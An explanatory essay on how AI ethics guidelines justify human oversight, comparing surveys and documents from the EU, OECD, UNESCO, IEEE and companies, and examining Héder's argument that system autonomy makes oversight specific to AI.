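# Human oversight in AI ethics guidelines, and which ethical concerns are specific to AI

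## What guidelines, autonomy and human oversight mean

An AI ethics guideline is a document that sets out how people who build, use or govern artificial intelligence ought to act, usually without the force of law. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published large numbers of them since the mid-2010s. Many call for human oversight, meaning arrangements that let people monitor a system and intervene in it, override it or stop it. The reason given is often autonomy. But "autonomy" has different meanings for machines and people, and an argument for oversight can rest on either meaning.

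### Guidelines, laws and technical standards

Héder (2020), in *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines*, closely examined seven of these documents. They came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states; the IEEE, an engineers' professional association; an expert group appointed by the European Commission; the US government; an academy in Beijing; Google; and Microsoft. Héder also cites larger reviews, which covered 22 and 84 documents. Transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy, well-being and the protection of human autonomy were recurring concerns. Héder connects human oversight with autonomy and accountability.

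Regulators and courts enforce laws, while a developer who ignores a guideline may lose customers or reputation. Laws also tend to be more detailed. Héder compares AI guidelines with the American code for steam boilers, which he says an engineering association devised in 1884 and lawmakers enacted in 1907, after explosions that killed anywhere from a handful of people to more than a thousand at a time. Lawmakers could specify the maximum pressure in pounds per square inch. Héder argues that complex and fast-changing technologies rarely allow this, so guideline writers address the conduct of developers instead, in fairly abstract terms. Such terms also suit anyone who wants to look responsible with little effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes a tendency among businesses, the military and some public administrations to "just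 talk" and carry on as before.

Technical standards are usually voluntary too, and differ from guidelines mostly in content. They fix vocabulary, measurements or methods so that different organisations can work to the same specification. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by its expert group in 2019, call for "proper oversight mechanisms" but don't specify how to engineer them. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), from two international standards bodies, covers some of that engineering: whether a controller can observe the system's state, how control transfers and what resources that takes, how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify the result.

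Standards and laws often grow out of guidelines. The IEEE intended its guideline as input for a series of standards, and the Commission's guidelines preceded the EU's AI Act, a binding law that entered into force in August 2024. A muddled reason in a guideline may therefore later be used to justify a legal duty.

### Four example systems

The word "system" covers machines that have little in common. Four invented ones mark out the range.

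A thermostat in a building's water boiler turns the burner on when the water is too cold and off when it is hot enough. No person takes part, but anyone with the manual can explain why the burner is running.

A welfare office might use a rule-based program to calculate benefits. Programmers have translated the regulations into explicit instructions that take the claimant's income, apply the allowance for each child, check the rent against the local ceiling, and output a monthly payment. The same facts always produce the same payment, and given enough time, an official can trace any figure back to the regulation or to a programmer's mistake in interpreting it.

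The same office scores claims for fraud with a model that was trained on examples rather than given written rules. Developers used past claims that investigators had marked as fraudulent or honest, and the training procedure adjusted the model's internal numbers until its scores roughly matched those marks. Claims with high scores go to an investigator, and a score alone does not stop a payment. When a claimant asks why her score was high, the developers may not have a good answer. This is an example of opacity, which means that users or developers have difficulty knowing why a system produced a given output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even an expert typically cannot identify the pattern behind a machine learning result.

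Finally, an AI agent investigates claims and suspends payments. An official gives it a goal, such as checking this month's high-scoring claims, and it pursues that goal using software tools. It queries the tax register, compares addresses, writes to a claimant for documents, processes her reply and, if its assessment goes against her, suspends the payment. Nobody has set the order of these steps, which differs from claim to claim.

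The borders between such systems depend partly on definitions. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), a standard vocabulary for AI, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. The thermostat comes close to meeting this definition. The benefits program is also a borderline case, because it does not learn, but some definitions of AI include systems that run on hand-written rules.

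### Two senses of autonomy

System autonomy is the degree to which a machine selects and carries out actions without human intervention. The AI agent has considerable system autonomy if it suspends a payment at night, when no official is working. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity and right to govern their own life and choices. A claimant exercises it when she gives up a job to care for her father, after working out that the benefit will cover the rent.

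Philosophers and engineers have long used the word "autonomy" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a strong notion, on which autonomy is the basis of responsibility and personhood, from a weaker technical one, on which a system is autonomous to a certain degree with respect to human control. A machine can have the second kind without the first, so even if the AI agent takes many steps unaided, it does not follow that anyone could sensibly blame it for a wrongful suspension.

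Standards bodies define even the technical sense of "autonomy" differently. ISO/IEC reserves the term for a system that can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions is automated. By these definitions, the boiler, the benefits program and the fraud model are automated rather than autonomous, and the AI agent probably is too, since an official sets its goal. BSI (2024), the British standards body, instead treats autonomy as a scale in a draft vocabulary for the future-flight industry, where it describes the level of human oversight and control of the system.

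BSI's definition may suit aviation, but it makes it hard to argue that systems need more oversight because they are autonomous. If high autonomy simply means little oversight, then "highly autonomous systems need more oversight" means "systems with little oversight need more of it", which gives no reason for adding oversight. Autonomy can be a reason only if the definition describes what the machine does without specifying who oversees it.

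Confusion also arises when one sentence uses both senses, as in "autonomous systems threaten autonomy". This is a causal claim that machines acting without intervention reduce people's capacity to govern their own lives, and it may hold for some machines and not others. It sounds almost true by definition only if we assume that a person must lose whatever autonomy a machine gains. A robot vacuum cleaner picks its own path across the floor and leaves its owner as free as before. The benefits program has very little system autonomy, but a single mistaken rule in it can wreck the carer's plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes how online sellers use detailed personal data to manipulate behaviour in ways that undermine autonomous rational choice. An operator could supervise every step of this manipulation and the customer would be no better off.

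Careful writing also sometimes shifts from one sense of autonomy to the other. Héder quotes the EU guidelines as saying that oversight helps ensure that an AI system "does not undermine human autonomy". He then argues that this requirement is special to AI because AI systems have an "elevated level of autonomy". He is supporting a requirement about people's autonomy with a claim about machines, without explaining how a machine's independence would reduce anyone's personal autonomy. His conclusion may still be right, because the EU sentence also mentions other adverse effects, and a machine that acts unattended could cause many of those.

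### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The term "loop" probably comes from control theory, where a system such as a thermostat measures its state, compares it with a target, adjusts, and measures again. The European Commission names three approaches to oversight, which differ in where they place the person.

A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. An official who must confirm each suspension before the AI agent carries it out is in the loop. This would be absurd for the boiler, since someone would have to approve every ignition of the burner.

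A human on the loop can intervene in the system's design and monitors its operation. For the fraud model, this could be a supervisor who doesn't see most individual claims but helps choose the score at which a claim goes to an investigator, tracks how many of those claims turn out to be honest, and raises the threshold if too many do.

A human in command oversees the system's whole activity and decides whether, when and how to use it. The head of the welfare office is in command if she can bar the AI agent from handling disability claims, or refuse to use it at all. One office could combine all three arrangements.

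Usage of these terms varies, which affects what people have to do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes the human on the loop as a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary, which puts more emphasis on intervention during operation than on design. It also lists a human-out-of-the-loop arrangement, in which the system runs without direct human input or intervention. In the debate on autonomous weapons, a person in the loop must initiate the weapon's action, and a person on the loop can abort it. Two organisations could therefore both promise a human on the loop and mean different jobs. A supervisor who shapes the fraud model's design and reads monthly figures, but cannot stop the model while it runs, would meet one description and not another.

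The three terms also don't specify what the person is there to achieve. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, lists what overseers are usually expected to do: make AI systems more accurate and safer, uphold human values, and build trust in the technology. These goals can compete for an official's time, since checking the fraud model's accuracy takes statistics on thousands of claims, while treating the carer decently takes an hour with her file and perhaps a conversation.

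### The two questions, and why the second matters

People automate tasks largely to stop doing them, so a demand for human oversight of an autonomous machine needs a justification. That justification has to connect what the machine does unattended with some harm or wrong that a person with the power to intervene could prevent or put right.

Whether that need is specific to AI affects who has to write rules. A concern is specific to AI if it arises from features of AI rather than from technology or automation in general. Héder checks this by replacing "AI" with "water boiler" in a guideline's sentences. If all technology shares the concern, general engineering ethics and product law could deal with it, and guideline writers could refer to existing work, as Héder suggests for generic requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people in ethics and policy may underestimate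 how far current regulation reaches, and gives product liability as an example. If the concern is specific to AI, nobody can expect older rules to have dealt with it, so new ones are needed.

The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that feedback on the EU guidelines indicated that existing law already reflected a number of their requirements, but in many economic sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. This suggests a gap in the law and is a decent argument for new rules of some sort. It does not make oversight an AI-specific concern, because the same law may cover the benefits program no better than the fraud model. If so, the gap concerns automation, and a rule for AI alone would fill only part of it.

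A wrong answer in either direction would do harm. A duty of oversight that applied only to AI could protect a claimant flagged by the fraud model but not one underpaid by the benefits program. It would also reward relabelling. Héder points out that developers have an incentive to define their work as something other than AI while AI projects face stricter requirements, and that the many inexact definitions of AI make this possible. The opposite mistake would leave the AI agent subject to product rules that regulators wrote with boilers in mind, which are unlikely to specify which official may reverse a suspension, or how quickly.

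Héder argues that the unusual system autonomy of AI makes oversight an AI-specific concern, and that guideline writers cannot import the methods for it from other engineering fields. A rival view is that oversight is an old demand on automation, which arises wherever a machine takes over a task and a person stays behind to supervise it. A third view is that institutions owe claimants a person who can hear their case and answer for the decision, whatever technology produced it. A fourth is that AI agents raise a new kind of concern, because a system that chooses its own steps and acts on the results is harder to supervise than one that only returns a figure or a score.

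## What AI ethics guidelines say about oversight, and the reasons they give

### How common the demand is

In surveys of AI ethics guidelines that count human oversight separately, the share of documents that mention it ranges from a little over half to about 70%. Two of the larger surveys give no figure because they treat oversight as a way of serving other values.

The highest figure comes from Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), who compared 36 documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a study from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They sorted the documents' principles into eight themes and found "human control of technology" in 69% of the documents. A document counted if it included a demand that a person review automated decisions, a demand that people be able to opt out of them, or a looser statement that humans should stay in control.

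Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, used a stricter test. He counted an issue as present only if a document discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, and ignored isolated mentions unless the whole guideline consisted of brief mentions. By this rule, 12 of his 21 documents (57%) dealt with "human oversight, control, auditing". According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), the published version of his study covered 22 documents and put the share at 54%, which also works out to 12 documents.

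Hagendorff's label covers different activities. An auditor may examine a system once a year and have no power to stop it. One of his 12 documents is a set of principles for accountable algorithms from a community of computer scientists working on fairness. Under these principles, developers should let outsiders probe and review an algorithm, which is presumably why Hagendorff applied the label, but the principles don't include having someone ready to intervene.

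The survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, is larger, with 84 documents. They grouped the contents under eleven values, of which transparency was the most common (73 documents) and solidarity the least (6). Oversight is not one of the eleven, but some documents recommend it as a means to achieve transparency, some to secure justice, and others to prevent harm. So the survey can't show what share of guidelines recommend oversight, although it is the best evidence on how often guideline writers invoke the values that might justify it. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) later reviewed 200 documents in *Worldwide AI Ethics* using 17 principles, and oversight was again not a separate one.

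Much of the disagreement between the counts therefore comes from how they define their categories and what they accept as a mention. Coders also have to use judgement. Hagendorff marked the OECD's 2019 principles as mentioning oversight, although they used the phrase "human determination" at the time. He did not mark Google's principles as mentioning accountability, although one of them was headed "Be accountable to people".

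The counts also depend on which documents each survey included. Hagendorff left out most corporate policies and most documents that refer only to one country. Jobin and colleagues included 19 documents from private companies and 18 from government agencies. More than a third of their 84 documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had issued its own. It is fairly safe to conclude that more than half of the prominent guidelines published up to 2020 dealt with human control in some form. None of these surveys separately counted how many called for a person with the power to stop a system.

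### What seven guidelines require

The wording of individual documents gives a better idea of what their writers wanted. The European Commission's expert group presented its guidelines in April 2019, after a draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The OECD adopted its principles a month later and revised them in 2024. Also in 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published principles backed by China's science ministry, and the IEEE published the first full edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*. UNESCO issued a recommendation in 2021. Google published principles in 2018 and replaced them in 2025. Microsoft published a short list of principles in 2018 and a detailed internal standard in 2022.

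| Guideline | Addressed to | What it requires | Reason stated | Role of system autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Developers and deployers | An arrangement such as a human in the loop, on the loop or in command | Personal autonomy, and avoiding other adverse effects | A premise in the assessment list |
| OECD, 2024 | Anyone with an active role in a system's lifecycle | Capacity for human agency and oversight; means to override, repair or decommission | Rights and democratic values; safety | Part of the definition of AI |
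| UNESCO, 2021 | Member states | That a person or legal entity can always be held responsible | Responsibility | Part of the definition of AI |
| IEEE, 2019 | Those who create and operate systems | That systems stay subordinate to human judgement and control | Human rights | Part of the document's subject |
| Beijing, 2019 | Researchers and developers | Continuing work to make systems more controllable | Safety and security | None |
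| Google, 2018 and 2025 | Google | Appropriate human direction and control; later, appropriate human oversight | Accountability; later, users' goals, social responsibility and law | None |
| Microsoft, 2018 and 2022 | Microsoft's own staff | Accountability; later, identified people able to oversee and control a system | Responsibility | None |

The EU text is the most specific about how oversight should be arranged. The expert group concedes that it is often neither possible nor desirable for a person to intervene in every decision cycle. It mentions other powers, such as deciding not to use a system in a given situation, leaving staff some discretion while they use it, or overriding one of the system's decisions. The group also wants public authorities to be able to exercise oversight within their mandates. In the welfare office from the earlier examples, both an outside inspector and the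 official who confirms suspensions would then oversee the system.

UNESCO defines oversight more broadly still, including oversight by the public as well as by individuals. It accepts that people will sometimes hand control to an AI system because the system does the job better, but only in limited contexts, and the decision must be made by people. As a rule, they should not hand over life and death decisions. Under this text, a hospital could let software schedule its operating theatres without anyone approving each slot, provided the hospital remained answerable for the schedule.

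The OECD's 2019 principles asked for safeguards such as a capacity for "human determination". According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, the revision changed this phrase to "human agency and oversight". The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that such safeguards should also address the risks of deliberate misuse, accidental misuse and use outside a system's intended purpose. "Determination" suggests that a person decides the outcome, but "oversight" also allows a machine to decide it while a person watches, so the new phrase may describe a weaker role for people, even though it sounds more concrete.

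The revision also called for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or that behave in undesired ways. The principle as adopted does not specify who or what would operate these mechanisms, so an automatic cut-off could satisfy it. A background note on the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* says the aim is to make these actions possible "by human interaction", but the principle itself does not include those words.

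Several of these requirements cover what a system or an organisation can do, but don't require anyone to be on duty. The Beijing principles call for developers to improve controllability, but an AI agent could have a working stop button and still run all night with nobody near it. UNESCO's requirement that someone be responsible could be met by naming the head of the welfare office, who might never look at a case. Both versions of Google's principles promise human control or oversight where "appropriate", and Google decides what is appropriate. Microsoft's 2018 list was even shorter. Hagendorff counted 75 words and marked it as covering accountability but not oversight. Microsoft's 2022 standard goes further by requiring teams to identify the people who will oversee and control a system, and to design the system so that they can.

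### Five reasons for oversight

The guidelines give five kinds of reasons for these requirements: personal autonomy, dignity, responsibility, safety, and public trust or legitimacy. A single document often combines several of them, but they justify different forms of oversight.

The EU expert group's first reason for human oversight is personal autonomy. Respect for human autonomy is one of its four basic principles, and the group argues that AI systems should leave people meaningful opportunities for choice and should not coerce, deceive or manipulate them. It derives the need for human oversight of AI systems at work from this principle. Jobin and colleagues found freedom or personal autonomy in 34 of their 84 documents, in a category that also included consent, choice and empowerment. Those documents covered concerns such as the freedom to withdraw consent and freedom from manipulation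 or surveillance. To protect these freedoms, they mostly recommended transparency, better public knowledge of AI, notice and consent, and restraint in collecting data. Jobin and colleagues do not list oversight among the means of protecting personal autonomy.

In Hagendorff's sample, by contrast, concern for personal autonomy does go together with a demand for oversight. Of the 12 documents he marked for oversight, 6 also discuss human autonomy, compared with 1 of the other 9. Accountability shows no such pattern, appearing in 9 of the 12 and 8 of the 9. Safety is in between, with 9 of the 12 and 6 of the 9. But the sample is small, and some of the documents that discuss both autonomy and oversight cover almost everything. The IEEE's is more than 100,000 words long. A document can also discuss two topics without offering one as the reason for the other. The EU guidelines explicitly give autonomy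 as a reason for oversight, but the other documents may not.

Even where guidelines explicitly connect oversight to autonomy, it matters whose autonomy the overseer protects. The expert group revised its assessment list in 2020, and Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) sets out the main questions. One is whether a system could affect human autonomy by interfering with the end-user's decision-making. In the welfare office, the end-user is the official. Letting him reject the fraud model's scores protects his judgement, but this helps the claimant only if he uses that judgement well, and she may have no say in the matter.

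Dignity appears less often, in 13 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read. None of them defines it beyond specifying that humans have it and robots do not, but they do give examples of what would violate it, including automated classification and unknowingly dealing with a machine. The EU expert group similarly argues that people should be treated as moral subjects, not as objects to be sorted and scored. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, had also appealed to dignity in a 2018 statement. The IEEE's reason probably belongs here too. Its statement that systems should remain subordinate to human judgement comes in a passage about why machines should not have rights equal to human rights, so the argument concerns the standing of people relative to machines more than the mistakes machines might make.

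If the reason for oversight is dignity, the overseer has to pay attention to the individual. A claimant whose payment the AI agent has suspended could reasonably want somebody to read her file and hear her explanation. A supervisor on the loop who checks monthly error rates may greatly improve the service without doing this for anyone. The same goes for an official who is nominally in the loop but confirms two hundred suspensions a day.

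Guideline writers appeal to responsibility far more often. Jobin and colleagues found responsibility or accountability in 60 of the 84 documents, though the documents rarely define either term and hold very different actors responsible, including developers, designers, institutions and industry as a whole. Some disagree about whether people must always be ultimately responsible or whether an AI system could itself be accountable in a human-like way. UNESCO's guideline is the clearest case of deriving oversight from responsibility, since it holds that an AI system can never replace the ultimate responsibility of people.

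Assigning responsibility does not always require anyone to watch the system. A manufacturer can be liable for a boiler that explodes in an empty building, and a welfare office can owe compensation for a suspension of benefits that no official saw. But it is harder to blame a particular official for a decision she could neither foresee nor prevent, so the argument for giving her real control is better when the aim is individual moral responsibility and not only legal liability. Guidelines that use "responsibility" for both liability and moral responsibility make their case for oversight look stronger than it is.

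Safety is at least as common a concern. Jobin and colleagues' category of non-maleficence, which includes safety, security and the prevention of harm, also appears in 60 documents. In this category, the documents recommend oversight processes such as tests, monitoring and audits by internal units, customers, users, independent third parties or government bodies, most of whom would not operate the system themselves. The OECD presented its 2024 clause on overriding and decommissioning systems as a response to safety concerns, and the Beijing principles likewise tie controllability to the safety of the system and its surroundings.

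Safety is the most flexible reason for human oversight, because it supports whatever prevents harm, whether or not a person is involved. A boiler's pressure-relief valve opens without waiting for a caretaker, and making it wait would get people killed. Depending on the system and the official, a fixed limit on the AI agent's suspensions per day might prevent more harm than a tired official would, or the official might do much better because she notices that the agent has misread a form in a way that no limit was designed to catch.

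The fifth reason is public trust. The OECD's preamble calls trustworthiness a key factor in the spread and adoption of AI, and refers to making it a basis for competition in the global market. Jobin and colleagues found references to trust in 28 of the 84 documents. Companies in particular stressed customer trust. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), Laux said that people tend to trust an AI system more when they are told there is a human in the loop. He added that this is more or less what a business or government using AI wants.

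The effect Laux describes comes from telling people about the human overseer, so an organisation could get the benefit without giving the overseer any time, information or power. This makes trust a poor reason for oversight if nobody checks whether the oversight works. A few guideline writers seem aware of this danger. According to Jobin and colleagues, one guideline includes a warning against excessive trust in AI, and a minority of sources include the argument that trust may reduce scrutiny of the people who make AI.

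Legitimacy is a more demanding version of the same reason, because people may have good grounds to reject a decision's authority even if they trust the machine that made it. UNESCO's reference to public oversight and the EU's to public authorities seem to address this, since both involve people who don't work for the organisation that runs the system. An official inside the welfare office can correct errors, but she has the same employer as the AI agent's operators and may share their wish to cut spending.

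### Where system autonomy enters the argument

None of the five reasons mentions system autonomy, and most of the seven guidelines do not base their case for oversight on it. The OECD's definition of an AI system says that levels of autonomy vary, but its principle on oversight does not refer to this, so the same request covers systems with little autonomy and systems with a lot. UNESCO's definition also mentions varying degrees of autonomy, but its passage on oversight argues from responsibility. The IEEE writes about "autonomous and intelligent systems" throughout, so autonomy helps define its subject, but it demands human control over the whole class, including systems that are intelligent in some sense but not very autonomous. The Beijing, Google and Microsoft texts ask for control or accountability without appealing to system autonomy.

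The EU expert group is the exception, because it treats a system's autonomy as a reason for extra oversight. In the assessment list attached to its 2019 guidelines, it asks developers whether they have a "self-learning or autonomous" AI system and, if so, whether they have put more specific mechanisms of control and oversight in place. It also asks whether there is a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, and whether this ends the process entirely, ends part of it, or hands control to a person. The list does not explain why self-learning or autonomous systems in particular need these mechanisms.

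The phrase "self-learning or autonomous" also joins two properties that raise different problems. A fraud model that retrains itself every week on new cases learns, but it only produces scores, and an investigator decides what to do with them. Its supervisor would worry that the model in use in June is no longer the one tested in January. An AI agent with a fixed model doesn't learn, but it might suspend payments overnight, when nobody is there to check. A mechanism that deals with one of these problems, such as monthly retesting, may do nothing for the other.

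In the 2020 revision the question became harder to interpret. Inside Global Tech gives it as whether a system is self-learning or autonomous, "or is it overseen" by a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. Read literally, this means that nobody oversees an autonomous system, which brings back the circularity that came with BSI's definition of autonomy. The expert group probably did not intend this, because a later question in the same list is about which oversight measures reflect the self-learning or autonomous nature of the system. Still, a developer could understandably read the earlier question literally and answer only that the system is autonomous.

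Héder justifies oversight by the unusual autonomy of AI systems, a reason that most of these seven documents do not give explicitly. He could still be right, since people who draft AI principles may take it for granted that AI systems act by themselves and see no need to write it down. But in that case, they have left the rest of the justification unwritten as well.

### From "it acts by itself" to "a person must oversee it"

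The claim that autonomous systems need human oversight requires an argument, even if it can seem obvious. A thermostat also acts by itself, yet nobody thinks a person must constantly supervise it. The argument therefore has to rest on something else that distinguishes an AI agent from a thermostat.

For safety, a complete version of the argument would go roughly as follows:

1. The system selects and carries out actions without a person's intervention.
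2. Some of those actions are likely to cause serious harm, and neither the system's design nor testing beforehand will reliably prevent this.
3. A person who oversaw the system would notice enough of the harmful actions in time, would have the power to stop or reverse them, and would not introduce as many errors as they removed.
4. No other precaution would do the same job as well at an acceptable cost.
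5. So a person must oversee the system.

The guidelines that mention system autonomy supply the first and last lines. The second line does not hold for the thermostat, because it has few possible actions and engineers understand them well. It plausibly holds for the AI agent, because the order of the agent's steps differs from claim to claim and its developers can't test every order. For a system that makes thousands of decisions a second, the second line may easily hold but the third may not, because no person could follow what the system does. High system autonomy can therefore make oversight both more desirable and less feasible. An ethics guideline can require people to notice errors and act on them, but whether they do is an empirical question.

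Each of the other reasons needs a different premise to support human oversight. For dignity, the premise is that some decisions about a person wrong her unless another person has considered her case. For individual responsibility, it is that somebody should be answerable for the outcome, and that she can be answerable only if she had real control over it. For personal autonomy, it is that the system's action pre-empts a choice that belongs to the affected person, and that an overseer would give that choice back. It is often doubtful that an overseer would do so, since an official who overrules the AI agent makes the choice himself. A right to refuse the automated process or appeal its result would serve the affected person's autonomy more directly. For trust, the premise must cover what the public would accept and whether it would be right to accept it.

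In most of these versions, the system's degree of autonomy matters fairly little. The dignity concern is that no person considered the case, which is as true of the benefits program as of the agent. Autonomy matters most in the safety version, because a machine that chooses among many possible actions is more likely to choose one that nobody planned for.

The EU expert group comes closest to addressing the fourth line of the argument. It says that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over an AI system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance the system needs. This treats oversight as one precaution among others. If the welfare office cannot have an official look at every score from the fraud model, it should test the model on many more past claims before using it and set tighter rules on what investigators may do with a score. The group doesn't say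 how much extra testing makes up for a given loss of oversight, and it probably couldn't have done so for every kind of system.

The rule makes sense for safety, although it may be hardest to follow where it matters most. An AI agent that handles every case differently is difficult to supervise and, for much the same reason, difficult to test. The rule also doesn't address all the other reasons for oversight. If the claimant complains that nobody listened to her before her payment stopped, the office can't answer her by showing that the agent performed well on ten thousand earlier claims.

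## The view that AI's autonomy makes oversight an AI-specific concern

Unlike most guideline writers, Héder explicitly gives system autonomy as a reason for human oversight. He thinks that much of what AI ethics guidelines contain applies to any technology, and a simple, fairly persuasive test supports this claim. His two main exceptions are oversight, because AI systems act more independently than other machines, and transparency, because they are harder to understand. His claim about oversight doesn't rest on the test, and applying the test to oversight mostly counts against it.

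### The seven documents and the test

Héder picked seven documents by hand because he wanted to find out what a rational guideline would look like, and he left counting principles to larger surveys. Each document had to tell practitioners and decision-makers what to do, address moral questions, be available in English and have the potential to influence many people. He concedes that judging potential influence is imprecise. He chose the IEEE's document for its breadth and its link to future standards, the EU's because he expected legislation to follow from it, and the Beijing principles because they could be taken as the Chinese state's position. The US document was a 2016 report from the Obama administration, and he was less sure that it would lead to any law. He also assumes that people reading a guideline want to do the right thing and have the resources to do it, so his criticisms concern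 what guidelines contain and would apply even if everyone complied.

His test is to replace "AI" with "water boiler" in a sentence of guidance. If the sentence "still makes sense and remains valid", the guidance is not specific to AI.

Héder starts with the EU expert group's principle that AI systems should neither cause nor worsen harm to human beings. The OECD wants AI systems to be safe and secure throughout their lifecycle, even under foreseeable misuse, and the IEEE wants creators and operators to provide evidence that a system is fit for its purpose. All three requirements apply equally to a boiler. Héder thinks they are redundant rather than wrong. One could defend including them because developers benefit from having everything in one document, but he says the documents are then too narrow, since they omit mundane requirements such as proper documentation of source code.

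Google promised to give people notice and a chance to consent when its AI technologies use their data. That promise makes no sense for a boiler, so Héder replaces "AI" with "information system" instead, and the promise makes sense again. He concludes that privacy isn't specific to AI either, though it would have counted as AI-specific if the boiler had been the only substitute. He adds that the law in most jurisdictions already required what Google was promising.

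The IEEE asks creators to adopt increased human well-being as a primary success criterion, and recommends measuring it by something better than economic output. The recommendation still makes sense when "boilers" is substituted for AI, but nobody asks boiler manufacturers to follow it. They have to obey safety, environmental and consumer law, and within those limits they may pursue profit. Héder still classes the recommendation as not specific to AI. He takes it as a sign that society now expects more of innovators in general, and thinks AI became the target because it arrived as those expectations were rising. This may be correct, but the substitution test can't establish it. A recommendation can make sense for boilers without anyone accepting it as a valid demand on their makers, and the test doesn't specify who decides what is valid.

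The article also uses "pass" and "fail" inconsistently. Héder first says that the sentences about harm and safety "fail" the test because they apply equally to boilers. On the next page, he says that the same sort of sentence passes, and that the privacy sentences would not pass because they don't fit boilers. It is safer to ignore both words and ask whether the sentence still holds after the substitution.

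### Why Héder thinks oversight and transparency are different

Héder connects the AI-specific concerns to three features of AI: autonomous decision-making, the ability to learn, and potentially high opacity. He bases his case for oversight mostly on autonomous decision-making, and his case for transparency on learning and opacity.

On oversight, Héder begins by arguing that regulating a technology is rational only if the technology matters, could have bad effects, and can be controlled by people. AI makes the last condition harder to meet, because people use it to hand over control. Héder's main example is the self-driving car, but the welfare office has the same difficulty. It uses an AI agent so that officials don't have to decide which register to query next. If they wrote out every step in advance, they would do most of the work themselves and end up with something like the benefits program.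 Yet the office also wants to prevent wrongful suspensions, and it can't list every way the agent might cause one. It may recognise some only afterwards, for example when the agent has treated a claimant's hospital address as evidence that she has moved out of her flat.

Héder calls this an "almost paradoxical tension" because we want to delegate control and also keep it. It isn't quite a paradox, since a manager in a similar position can let an employee choose the steps and still veto the result. The tension becomes a practical conflict when checking the result takes nearly as much work as the delegation saved, as when an official has to reread the whole file before confirming each suspension.

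Héder also describes a "double indirection". With many complex technologies, regulators already guide the developers instead of regulating the product directly. AI adds another step, because developers don't choose each of the system's actions either. They decide which decisions to delegate to the system and how. A committee writing an AI guideline can therefore only guide developers on how to guide systems. He suggests that this distance may explain why the guidelines are "abstract to the point of ineffectiveness". It also makes some of them ambiguous. An instruction to avoid bias could mean that the developers of the fraud model shouldn't select past cases mostly from one poor district, or that the finished model's scores must meet some standard.

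Double indirection may be the best argument for Héder's view, although he uses it to explain why guidelines are vague, not to justify oversight. Programmers wrote the rules of the benefits program, so someone can check them against the regulations before the program runs, but nobody wrote down what the AI agent will do with a particular claim. If neither the committee nor the developer can decide this beforehand, there is some reason to have a person present when the agent handles the claim.

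The case for treating transparency as an AI-specific concern is more straightforward. The IEEE says that the basis of a particular decision by an autonomous or intelligent system should always be discoverable. Héder thinks this makes sense only for AI, provided that we don't count a thermostat's switching as a decision. He concedes that a mechanical system can also become opaque as documents go missing and the people who understood it retire. But some AI methods produce models that are opaque from the start, even when the documents are in order and everyone who worked on the model is still available. He also warns that a developer could publish an unmanageable amount of code and claim to have released everything, without helping outsiders understand the system.

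In the discussion at the end of the article, Héder calls transparency and human oversight the most genuinely AI-specific issues, and the body of the article is consistent with this. The abstract can give the opposite impression. It says that many concerns in the guidelines are not specific to the technology, "but are rather about transparency and human oversight", which reads as if these two were among the concerns that AI shares with other technologies.

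His direct argument for putting oversight in this group is only a few lines long. He claims that guideline writers can't import the methods from other fields, but concedes that people should keep the possibility of oversight with any technology, "even with water boilers". On his account, then, the need for oversight is general and only the methods are new.

He also limits the argument to some kinds of AI. A traditional chess program is less autonomous and less like an agent, so the point about handing over control matters less for it. He notes that computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, yet no wave of ethics guidelines followed. If so, the distinction that matters for oversight is between kinds of AI, rather than between AI and other technology.

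### Two other lists of what is new

*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compares the principles in six prominent documents and finds that four principles from bioethics cover most of them: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. It adds only one, explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for the way it works.

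Floridi and Cowls place the power to delegate decisions and take them back under autonomy. In medicine, that principle protects a patient's right to decide about her own treatment. With AI, it also covers people's power to decide which decisions a machine should make. Floridi and Cowls agree with Héder that transparency is new, but they treat human control as a new application of an old principle. This disagreement is smaller than it looks, since a new application may still need new methods. But it depends on the premise, which Héder leaves out, that a machine's decision takes away a choice that belonged to a person.

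The European Commission's 2020 White Paper is closer to Héder's list. It names opacity, complexity, unpredictability and partially autonomous behaviour as characteristics of many AI technologies that can make it hard to verify compliance with existing law. The Commission's accompanying report on safety and liability adds connectivity and dependence on data, but it also covers robotics and internet-connected devices, so it does not present these as features of AI alone.

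The White Paper, however, proposes mandatory requirements, including human oversight, for high-risk applications, which it identifies mainly by their sector and by what is at stake in the particular use. It does not make oversight depend on how autonomous a system is. One of its examples of oversight is a rule that only a person may reject an application for social security benefits. That rule would be just as useful to a claimant if the benefits program had proposed the rejection. The Commission's list supports Héder on what is unusual about AI, but the Commission would require oversight in such a case because the decision is important.

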